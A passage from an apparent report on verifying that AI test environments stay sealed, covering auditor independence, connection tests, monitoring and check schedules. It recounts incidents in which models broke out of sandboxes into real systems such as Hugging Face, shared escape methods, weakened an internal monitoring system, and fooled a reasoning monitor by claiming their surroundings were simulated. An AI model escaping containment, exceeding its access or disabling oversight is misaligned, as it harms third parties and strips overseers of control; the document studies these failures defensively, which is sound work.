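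Companies have a reason to hesitate before giving outside auditors access, because a detailed description of a defence also helps an attacker. The remedies include secure rooms for reading sensitive material and access that expires. OpenAI used time limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing group, inspect the private reasoning of two of its models. Containment audits can expose less sensitive material, since Ines can test an internet connection without seeing the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the files that hold them are what a thief would most want.

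The remaining choice is whether to employ auditors or hire an outside firm. Employees know the systems and keep secrets inside the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and must be given sensitive data. If it also sells the company advice or software, it has a conflict of interest. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. They cite Monzo, a British bank that outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, later shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

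The paper recommends that auditors who come from technical teams have a cooling-off period before they audit controls they helped design. If Joel moved to internal audit in October, someone else should audit Range 4 for a while.

### Who picks and pays the verifier

These proposals rest mostly on professional standards and what seems plausible. The evidence about who should choose and pay a checker is firmer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

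Since 1996, Gujarat had required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

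But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200 at the time. This was less than the measurements cost to take, so auditors were probably skipping some.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which funds such evaluations) to follow new rules. These plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, and every auditor knew there was a 20 per cent chance of one. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

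Under the old rules, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, and 29 per cent of audits falsely showed a plant in compliance. Under the new rules, the plant no longer chose or paid its auditor, and someone might repeat the auditor's measurements. Auditors were then 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the result held when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each, so the improvement came from auditors reporting more honestly rather than from better auditors replacing worse ones.

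The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, since the regulator reserved them for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks, or the back-checks without random assignment. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Enforcement is one clear difference, since Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, whereas a contractor that fails Joel's test loses something only if its customers are willing to stop work.

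A much larger but non-experimental study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide, all by one large auditing company. Global brands rely on such audits, but they can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits.

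Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the same factory before, and when the team had less experience or less training. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the brand buying its goods, paid for the audit. Short and colleagues expected returning auditors to miss things because people look where they looked last time and come to see matters from the managers' side.

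These audits were not randomly assigned, so the results could have other explanations. An auditor may report few violations because the auditor is lenient or because the factory is good, and suppliers that pay for their own audits might differ from other suppliers. Still, the result on payment agrees in direction with the Gujarat experiment.

The findings on experience and familiarity suggest that after two years at Range 4, Joel will be better at testing networks in general but worse at noticing what is odd about that range. The company can keep his experience and limit this problem by moving him between ranges. But rotation won't be enough if the operator still chooses the verifier. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit one plant, and its auditors still filed false reports.

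This evidence is a reason not to let Ruth pick the verifier for Range 4 or pay for Joel's hours from her budget. Someone outside her department could draw a name for each check from a pool of trained engineers, pay for the time from a central budget, and have a colleague repeat one check in five without warning.

### What more separation costs

Each of these measures moves the checker further from the operator, which has drawbacks. In 1993 the economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modelled a firm whose owner can't fully observe the manager. The owner can use an internal auditor, who is cheap but may collude with the manager, or an external one, who is honest but expensive.

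Collusion in a test range will probably be a favour rather than a bribe. Joel might find an open route on Thursday and agree with Ruth not to file the result until her run ends on Friday. The company can't afford to send Ines every week to prevent this, but it can send her in weeks chosen at random.

Suppose that Joel gains G if the favour stays hidden and loses L if Ines discovers it, and that she turns up with probability p. The favour is worth the risk to him as long as (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. At Gujarat's rate of one back-check in five, L has to be more than four times G before honesty is the better choice for him. When the gain is only a colleague's gratitude, a penalty is still necessary, but it doesn't need to be severe.

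An auditor's honesty is also less useful if they don't know what to test. Schuett notes that external auditors may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and that an audit usually covers a single moment. For example, Joel knows that Range 4's software server also supplies forty other teams, but Ines may not find this out in a week.

In Gujarat this mattered little, because the back-checkers knew which pollutants to measure and where. AI test ranges have no equally settled list of what to measure. If a company replaces a knowledgeable insider with an outsider who lacks that knowledge, the outsider could report truthfully on the wrong boundaries.

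Adding checkers instead of replacing them can also backfire. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make a nuclear site less secure. Each guard may relax because the others are there, a new guard may be a thief, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. Schuett quotes a similar criticism of the Three Lines Model, that putting several people in charge leaves no one really in charge.

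The benefit of a second verifier depends on how independent the two are. Suppose, for illustration, that Joel finds 80 per cent of open routes and misses 20 per cent. If an equally good second verifier works independently, the share that both miss falls to 4 per cent. But if each is less careful because the other is also checking, and finds only 55 per cent, together they miss about 20 per cent. That is no better than Joel did alone, and the company now pays two people. If both run the same faulty script, the second verifier adds nothing.

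Schuett accepts that overlapping work can be wasteful, but thinks companies facing catastrophic risks should prefer too much coverage to too little. This seems right for containment if the checks differ, so Joel and Lena should use different tools and file their results before seeing each other's.

Back-checks are also less open to Sagan's objection than a second routine check is. Joel has a reason to relax if a parallel verifier may catch what he misses, but he is more likely to take care if someone will later repeat a sample of his work, because any misses they find will count against him.

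### Options for a small team, a large laboratory and a contractor

A start-up with a dozen engineers can't staff three lines. In Gomez and colleagues' illustrative audit plan, one review of how a company responds to incidents takes 80 days. The start-up's cheapest option is to have an engineer from another project run the connection test, with permission to view the settings but not change them. The checker then still has an insider's knowledge. But in a small company, two engineers may end up checking each other's work, and both may become lenient.

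For a modest fee, an outside engineer can repeat a few of these tests on days the team doesn't know in advance. The chief executive or a board member should choose and pay that engineer. If the start-up can't afford this, it can at least give one person the duties of internal audit and direct access to the board, as Schuett proposes for medium-sized research laboratories. That person shouldn't also run the range.

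A large laboratory has the resources to separate checkers fully from operators, and has more need to because its directors are further from the work. It can draw verifiers from a central security group that has no rights to edit the ranges, and set up an internal audit team under someone who answers to the board. If most of these people are employees, they can inspect logs and settings without sending them outside the company. Relying on employees entirely risks capture, so the head of audit should hire outsiders for part of the work, including some of the back-checks. These arrangements will take staff time and occasionally cause delays. The laboratory should decide beforehand that late results are acceptable, because operators will otherwise raise the question each time a check gets in their way.

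A contractor such as the one that runs Range 7 has customers who can do the checking. Owen, its own security engineer, knows the range well, but his salary depends on keeping those customers happy. If the customers send their own verifiers, the buyer pays, and the supply-chain auditors reported more violations when the buyer paid. But a buyer who wants results within 48 hours isn't neutral either, and four customers who each send a verifier may each assume that the other three are being thorough.

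The customers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor at random, sets a flat fee and gives all of them the result. This comes closest to the Gujarat rules, and the contractor would face one demanding inspection instead of four hurried ones. Competing developers would first have to agree on who runs the fund and what the auditor may tell each of them. A developer acting alone can still adopt part of the arrangement by paying for the check, sending a different engineer each time and not announcing the day.

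## What an integrity check has to test

An independent and honest verifier can still approve an open boundary if he tests the wrong thing. In Range 4, Joel's check has seven steps. He states the boundary as a claim that a test could prove false, compares the live settings with the approved ones, and tries to break out from inside. Then he sets off the alarms, reviews who holds access, saves evidence that a stranger could recheck, and signs with his name, the date and an expiry date.

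### The claim, the settings and the way out

Before Joel can test the claim "No machine in Range 4 can open a connection to an outside address", he has to decide what would make it false. He should take the list of machines from the network itself, because the team's spreadsheet may not include the two that joined last week. He should test from the account that runs the model's commands, since his own may have different rights. He also has to decide whether the shared software server counts as outside. He writes all this down before he begins, because once he has results he may be tempted to call an odd one an exception. The finished claim might read: "From every machine on the network's list today, using the model's account, nothing sent to an address outside Range 4 arrives, except requests to the model's API."

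Next Joel compares the live settings with the approved version, which the company keeps where Ruth's team can read it but not edit it. This catches narrow openings that his connection test will probably miss. He might try only 20 of the billions of outside addresses, but a rule that lets traffic through to just one address will show up as a difference between the two files. He should also ask whether the AI test needs all the access that the approved version allows. In the Kimi K3 case, somebody had approved access to GitHub, so comparing the files alone might have found nothing wrong.

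The boundary can be open even when the settings match. A machine may have a second network connection that the file doesn't cover, or a new rule may not take effect until someone restarts the firewall. So Joel logs in to each machine and runs a script that tries to reach an outside server the company owns, while a colleague at the other end watches for anything that arrives. The colleague is needed because a message can get out even when the reply can't get back, and Joel would then see only an error. He also runs the script on an ordinary office computer, which should be able to reach the server. If it can't, the script is broken or the server is down, and forty failed attempts in Range 4 don't show that the boundary is closed.

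Other layers of defence in a range can spoil this test, because one layer can fail without any visible effect while the others hold. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, and to block the action before it runs. If Joel ran his test through a model with this safeguard, the classifier might block it, and he would record a pass even though the firewall was open. He has to test the firewall directly from the machine and test the classifier separately.

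Joel's script tries only the routes he knows about. To look for unknown flaws, developers now set models to attack the boundary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models continuously trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. If the models fail, this shows only that they found no way out in the time they had.

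### Alarms, logs and monitors

While he is inside, Joel also attempts a forbidden connection that should set off an alarm, and times how long it takes for someone who can stop a run to pick up the phone. He should do this at night as well as in working hours. If the software sends the alert to a chat channel that nobody reads until morning, the alarm has still failed.

Then he looks for his own attempt in the log, because a log that has stopped recording can look just like one from a week when nothing happened. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its services into several smaller ones, and one of them lacked a setting it needed to publish customers' audit logs. That service then dropped records of events such as someone creating an API key or adding a user. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the number of records.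 It began to investigate on 19 February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

Engineers fixed the fault in just over two hours, but some of the data was permanently lost, including who had taken each action and from what internet address. These logs weren't used to contain models, but a test range's logs could fail in the same way. OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in the number of events of each type. Range 4 could use the same monitoring between Joel's visits.

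Monitors that judge a model's behaviour are harder to test than logs. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents at Irregular. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them after the incidents and knew what they had to catch. Another set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Joel should therefore include a case in which the model's written reasoning gives an innocent explanation for a forbidden act, and make sure that at least one alarm depends only on network traffic.

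During training, a monitor can also change the model it watches. If a model's reward falls when the monitor catches a behaviour, the model may learn to evade the monitor while continuing the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in training to avoid encouraging this. It kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand or an updated classifier was ready.

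In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Joel's comparison of live and approved settings should therefore cover the monitor as well as the firewall. OpenAI will let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, assess its monitoring, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

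### Access, evidence and a signature

Joel then lists everyone and everything that could change the boundary or pass through it, including the engineers who can edit the firewall, the administrators of the software server, automated accounts, and any AI agents that work on the company's infrastructure. He asks Marta to justify each entry. He often finds someone who has moved to another project but still has access, or a permission that was meant to last one weekend.

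A short list is easier to review. As part of the security effort it began in April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems holding model weights or customer data. The review also depends on the logs. If they have lost the record of who created a key, as OpenAI's did, Joel can see that the key exists but may not be able to identify its creator.

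For evidence, he needs more than the word "passed". A stranger such as Ines should be able to repeat the check from his record and see where her result differs. For one Monday in October, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What Joel records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The full wording, with its one exception |
| Machines | All 40, from the network's own list at 9:40 |
| Settings | Fingerprints of the live and approved files; no differences |
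| Way out | Version of the script, the 20 addresses, the raw output, the outside server's log |
| Alarm | Attempt at 10:14; duty engineer answered at 10:19; entry found in the log |
| Access | 31 accounts; two without a current reason, reported to Marta |
| Not tested | Unknown flaws in the sandbox software |
| Signature | Joel, 12 October 2026; expires 19 October, or sooner if the settings or the model change |

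A fingerprint here is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so Ines can tell whether she has the version Joel saw. The "not tested" row makes it harder for a manager to assume that Joel's signature covers more than he meant it to. The expiry date keeps anyone from treating October's pass as current the following March.

Records like this could also support the larger safety documents that developers have begun to write. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, though OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.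 If a safety case relies on a sandbox being sealed, it needs a recent test result to support that claim.

### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It wrote that it should also have set explicit limits in the prompt, had a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, and used monitoring that allowed intervention during a run. It says it now follows the same practices internally as it asks of outside testers.

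These practices include a sandbox closed to the internet by default, verification before every evaluation, and live monitoring. They also include work before the first run that goes well beyond Joel's connection test. The model due for testing should first study the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then try to escape. It should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds, and people should supervise it closely. The attempt should take place without internet access and ideally with a second sandbox around the first, so that an escape leads only into another closed environment.

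Testers should also confirm that the challenge has a solution. A model that can't complete a task as intended will often look for another way, which may take it out of scope. In two of the incidents at Irregular, the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its intended target. In Range 4, Joel can add a simple test that the target machine is on and responding. This doesn't test the firewall itself, but a model is more likely to probe the firewall if the exercise is broken.

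The prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, with those limits written as instructions. If somebody opens a route to the internet by mistake, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model then has to work out which other statements are unreliable.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that this helps, though not equally with every model. The company reran the models from points within the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A clear prompt is therefore worth having, but Joel can't rely on it in place of a closed connection.

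The practices cover testing in more detail than proof. They don't include a record that an outsider could recheck, a review of who can change the settings, or a signature with an expiry date. A tester could follow all of them and, three months later, have no evidence beyond its own word that it verified the sandbox on a given day. A developer could fix this by asking the tester for the record along with the results.

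A check made only before every evaluation can also miss a fault that appears later. One evaluation may consist of thousands of runs over two or three days, and a boundary that was closed for the first run may be open for the nine-hundredth. If each sandbox automatically tries the forbidden connection when it starts, such a fault will affect fewer runs.

### A test can become unsafe without changing

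Suppose that in March Priya invents a shipping company for a scenario in Range 7 and confirms that nobody has registered its name as a web domain. In June a real business registers it. Every file in the range still matches its approved version, but the model's instructions now name a real target. Irregular warns of this in its account of the incidents. Because people constantly create new domains, it recommends reviewing and revalidating each test before every run.

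The firm seems to have made a different mistake, since the real domain apparently already existed when its engineers chose the name. But looking the name up again covers both cases, because it gives the tester a second chance to find what it missed in the first search.

Priya could avoid the problem by using a web address ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But a model may recognise the ending and conclude that the scenario is fake. The test would then show how it behaves in an exercise, which may differ from how it behaves in a real attack.

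Other things outside the range change besides names. An address on the allowlist can pass to a new owner, or a supplier can add features to a service that used to do only one thing. Joel's comparison of files won't show either change, because the approved text hasn't changed. Someone has to look up what each outside name and address in the file refers to today.

### Why reading old records is a weak substitute

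Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but it usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. Sampling takes little effort and works well for common faults. If one run in twenty is affected, a reviewer who reads 60 transcripts chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of reading at least one that shows the problem.

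It works badly for rare ones. Among the 141,006 runs in its first review, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems. If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the runs, the chance of missing any particular affected run is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all six is (1 − *f*)⁶. So the chance of reading at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)⁶

With a 1 per cent sample, about 1,400 transcripts, this chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, the reviewer would have to read about 39 per cent of the runs, some 55,000 transcripts.

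Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the reviewer recognises every affected run they read. If they recognise only half, reading 39 per cent of the runs gives about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one affected run. Four of the six affected runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each, so a 39 per cent sample would include at least one run from each incident only about 13 per cent of the time.

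Reading transcripts also reveals a fault in the boundary only if a model happened to run into it and left a trace. On a machine with an open route, one test connection to an outside address would have revealed the fault before any model used it.

Companies still need old records to find out what has already happened, but a search can miss whole groups of them. Anthropic's first review covered runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. That set included the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

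Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

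This is good evidence that there were not many similar incidents, but weaker evidence that there were none. Finding the four again shows that the method can work, but a method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The first stage would also have dropped any transcript with no recognisable sign of internet access. Anthropic could measure how often the search misses incidents by planting artificial transcripts of break-ins among the real ones and counting how many it finds.

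Few companies could attempt a search on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows of it, and that the case shows how expensive it is to find out. A smaller tester that hasn't checked its boundaries may never learn what crossed them. The connection test costs such a firm much less than a transcript search.

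### Time, realism and internet access

Joel's steps take different amounts of time. If Range 4's forty machines all run the script at once, and each tries 20 addresses and waits five seconds for each, the connection test takes under two minutes. Comparing files is about as quick. Looking up every outside name may take an hour, and the access review may take an afternoon, because Marta has to ask people why they need their permissions.

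Having a model attack the sandbox takes much longer. In the incidents at Irregular, runs lasted up to 34 hours, and an escape attempt of that length would use about 70 per cent of a 48-hour deadline before the tester had measured anything the customer asked for. Anthropic suggests doing this work at length before the evaluations begin. If the tester receives the model only when the 48 hours start, the developer has to allow extra days or run the attack itself on an identical copy of the environment.

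Developers can share some of the cost of these checks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the testing firm involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One thorough check of a shared environment protects every developer that uses it, as long as each knows which version the verifier tested.

Strict isolation during testing may postpone harm until after release. Extra days can't remove this drawback, and testers and developers disagree about it. Irregular wants controlled internet access to make tests realistic. Without that realism, a model may do worse in the test than it would for a criminal after release, and its developer might then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

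OpenAI takes the strictest position, but its position is about training. It believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the state of alignment research, monitoring and the security of the internet's infrastructure. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations is also no live internet access. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. The two companies and Irregular therefore differ less than they seem to, since Irregular asks for controlled access in some tests and Anthropic is willing to consider it.

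The case for realistic testing applies better to AISI, which gave its agents internet access on purpose and so had to weigh what that access added to the test against what the agents might do with it. It doesn't excuse the open connection at Irregular, which nobody had intended.

A tester can often avoid the choice by copying what the task needs into the range, such as software packages, manuals and a few imitation websites. The copies take work to build and go out of date. They can also make a failure of the boundary worse, because the tester can rely less on a model to notice that it has reached the real internet when the imitations are good. In one of the incidents, an internal research model at Anthropic spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica.

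If Ruth's scenario does need the live internet, Joel has to test a different claim, that whenever a run leaves its scope, the monitor ends it before any harm occurs. He can set up a company-owned server, list it as out of scope, have a test agent contact it, and see whether the run ends. He should try this early in a run and again after several hundred turns, since most of the incidents at Irregular happened late in a run.

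Joel also has to count how often the monitor ends harmless runs. Suppose it raises a false alarm once in every 1,000 turns and a run lasts 300 turns. It would then end about 26 per cent of harmless runs, and the longest and most realistic ones would be ended most often. Ruth would soon want to make the monitor less sensitive. Each time she lowers its sensitivity, Joel has to repeat the test with the out-of-scope server, because the monitor's earlier pass applied to the old setting.

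## How often to check

Joel's signature on Range 4 expires after a week. Whether that is too long depends on how often boundaries fail, how many kinds of failure he can find, and how quickly a model could do harm through a failed boundary.

### Dates, events and runs

A company can schedule checks by the calendar, in response to events, or at the start of every run.

| Trigger | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
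|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as every Monday | Forgotten routes, changes nobody reported, permissions that outlived their purpose | Anything that opens and does harm between two dates |
| Event, such as a new model, changed settings, a new partner or an incident | Old decisions and assumptions that no longer fit | Changes that nobody thought of as an event |
| Every run | A route that is already open when the run starts | Routes that open later in the run, and anything too slow to test each time |

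Calendar checks are useful because they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. The engineer who forgot to close his route on Wednesday doesn't report it, but Joel still finds it on Monday.

Event checks depend on someone recognising the event. Neither that engineer nor the administrators of the shared software server would have thought their changes concerned Joel. Even a large event check can come late. One of the break-ins at Irregular dated from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but Anthropic did not start looking until July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident.

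A written list of events that call for a check makes such gaps less likely. It should include the publication of a flaw in any software that a boundary relies on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a recently disclosed flaw on 19 July. Once a flaw is public, Joel shouldn't wait until Monday to check whether Range 4 has it.

A check at the start of every run tests the exact configuration the model is about to use. With thousands of runs in two or three days, it has to be automatic and quick. It can try to reach forbidden addresses, but Marta can't justify everyone's permissions before every run. If the automatic test wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs, three out of 3,000 runs will wait for an engineer, which is tolerable. It would be worse if the test broke and passed every run, so Joel still has to test it on a fixed date.

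### How many boundaries are open at once

Suppose each environment fails at a constant average rate of λ times a year, and nobody notices a failure until the next check. Checks happen every τ years, and Joel finds and immediately repairs any failure.

At time *t* after a check, the probability that the boundary has stayed closed is e^(−λt), so the probability that it is open is 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval, from 0 to τ, gives the fraction of the time that the boundary is open:

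1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

When λτ is small, this is roughly λτ/2, because the chance of a failure during the interval is about λτ. On average the failure happens halfway through, so the boundary is open for the remaining half.

If 100 environments each fail silently at a rate of once every two years, λ is 0.5. With yearly checks, λτ is also 0.5 and the formula gives 0.213, so about 21 environments are open at any moment. With monthly checks, λτ is about 0.042 and about 2 are open. With weekly checks, the average falls to about 0.5.

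Checking more often doesn't stop boundaries from failing. Under monthly checks, the 100 environments still have about 50 failures a year, and each lasts about two weeks on average. If a model can do serious harm in three days, most of those failures last long enough for it to do so.

### Failures the check can't find

The calculation assumed that Joel finds every fault. But he might never try the one outside address that a faulty rule lets through, and then he would miss the fault every month.

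Suppose his monthly check can find only 80 per cent of failures, and the rest persist until the company rebuilds each environment from scratch after two years. The failures he can find occur 0.4 times a year and the others 0.1 times. Under the λτ/2 shortcut, the failures he can find leave an environment open for 0.4 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or 1.7 per cent of the time. The others add 0.1 × 2 ÷ 2, or 10 per cent, for a total of about 12 per cent. The exact calculation gives about 11 per cent, partly because one environment can have both kinds of failure at once.

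The same calculation for other intervals and better tests gives the number of environments open at any moment, out of 100:

| Interval | Joel can find all failures | 95 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21 | 22 | 25 |
| Monthly | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Weekly | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |

A company that checks once a year should first check more often, because even the weakest test in the table leaves far fewer environments open when Joel runs it monthly. After that, improving the test's coverage helps more than shortening the interval. Running the 80 per cent test weekly instead of monthly closes only one more environment, while switching to a monthly test that finds 95 per cent of failures closes seven more. Even if Joel ran the 80 per cent test continuously, about nine environments would still be open.

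The company can also rebuild its environments more often. With the same monthly 80 per cent test, rebuilding every six months cuts the number open from 11 to 4, as good a result as the better test achieves. This is useful when nobody knows what the test is missing, because a rebuild removes forgotten changes without anyone having to find them. A rebuild doesn't remove a mistake in the approved design, because the engineers will build it in again.

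### A model that looks for gaps

These figures depend on a constant failure rate, on failures that are independent of one another, and on nobody trying to cause them.

Ordinary work already makes the first two assumptions doubtful. Settings are more likely to go wrong in a week when engineers change them than in a quiet one. One bad change to the software server could also open Range 4 and forty other teams' environments on the same afternoon. The long-run average might still be two open environments in 100, but there could be months with none open followed by a fortnight with forty.

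When a model searches for weaknesses, the failure rate depends on the model's skill and what it has already learned. According to OpenAI's published timeline, models first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, two weeks after the earliest recorded sign of unauthorised communication between them. An outage in early July led OpenAI to open a security incident and rebuild the affected service. The timeline dates the completed rebuild and the models' return to the internet to the same day, 8 July. The comparison is rough, because the first episode came during training and the second during evaluations, but the rate was plainly not constant.

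The failures were also not independent. Models shared their methods, so one model's success made it easier for others to succeed. Axios reports that a different model, in a separate test on 19 July, gained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

If a model finds a new way out about once a day after each repair, then with weekly checks λτ is 7 and the boundary is open 86 per cent of the time. Daily checks only reduce this to 37 per cent. A company in that position needs to stop the model or build a stronger boundary.

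The average also becomes less useful. A forgotten route does no harm while the range is idle, but a model that keeps trying addresses may find the route soon after it opens. The company then needs to know how many gaps it closes before the model can do harm.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have long planned for an adversary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states aren't diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. To decide how often to inspect, it starts with the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary lists these conversion times and the corresponding target times for detecting a diversion, called timeliness goals.

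| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency can accept longer detection times for a state in which it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

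The goals don't match the conversion times exactly. A state could convert plutonium metal within ten days, while an agency that met its one-month goal might not detect the loss for another three weeks. The conversion figures leave out transport and final assembly, which would take the state more time. Even so, the goal for the most dangerous material is looser than the reasoning behind it suggests.

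These goals apply to abrupt diversion, in which a state removes enough material for a bomb in a short time. For plutonium, the agency puts this amount at 8 kilograms. A state could also take small amounts over a longer period, which the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary calls protracted diversion. Inspectors can detect this by comparing how much material should be present with how much there is. AI companies need a similar check for slow changes. Comparing logs across May and June could show that odd messages between models were increasing, even if a single day's log might show only one.

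The IAEA also requires states to send it updated design information when they plan a modification that matters for safeguards, so inspectors don't have to discover every change on their next visit.

By this reasoning, the interval between checks on a test range, plus the time needed to act on a finding, should be shorter than the time in which a breach could do serious harm. Like the IAEA, the company should assume a prepared adversary. In Range 4, that means a capable model already running when the boundary opens, which uses the gap immediately.

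### What the calendar can't do

OpenAI's models were back on the internet on Wednesday 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. A company that tested its boundaries every Monday would have tested them on 6 July, before the rebuild was complete, and on 13 July, two days after the break-in.

Suppose a breach takes three days to do serious harm and boundaries fail at random times. With weekly checks, the chance that one falls within those three days is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The chance is about 10 per cent with monthly checks and less than 1 per cent with yearly ones. Of the roughly 50 failures a year in the 100 environments, monthly checks would catch about five in time and weekly checks about 21. This assumes that Joel's test can detect the failure, but he would probably have missed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's models used.

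Three days may also be generous. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the attack. The shortest run in the Irregular incidents took about 10 hours. If Joel checked once a day, he would have a 42 per cent chance of checking during a run that long, and the harm might already be done by then.

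A company could hardly have Joel check every hour, but an automatic test at the start of each run can find an open route before the model uses it, and a monitor can watch for gaps that open later. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

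Someone also has to act quickly on the alert. OpenAI received a warning about suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

With automatic tests and monitors in place, Joel's calendar checks serve mainly to confirm that those tests and monitors still work. Suppose each of the 100 environments has a monitor that also fails silently once in two years. If Joel tests both the boundary and the monitor once a year, on the same day, then at any moment about six environments have an open boundary and a failed monitor. If he tests both monthly, the two failures overlap for a total of about 20 days a year across all 100 environments. Testing the monitor two weeks after the boundary cuts this to about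 13 days, because one of the two has then always been tested within roughly the past two weeks. These figures assume that the failures are independent, so they don't cover a model that both opens the boundary and disables the monitor.

For Range 4, a reasonable schedule would be an automatic connection test at the start of every run and Joel's main checks once a week. The company would also have a model attack the boundary whenever a new model arrives, and rebuild the range twice a year. Any event on the written list would trigger an extra check.

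### Where to send extra checks

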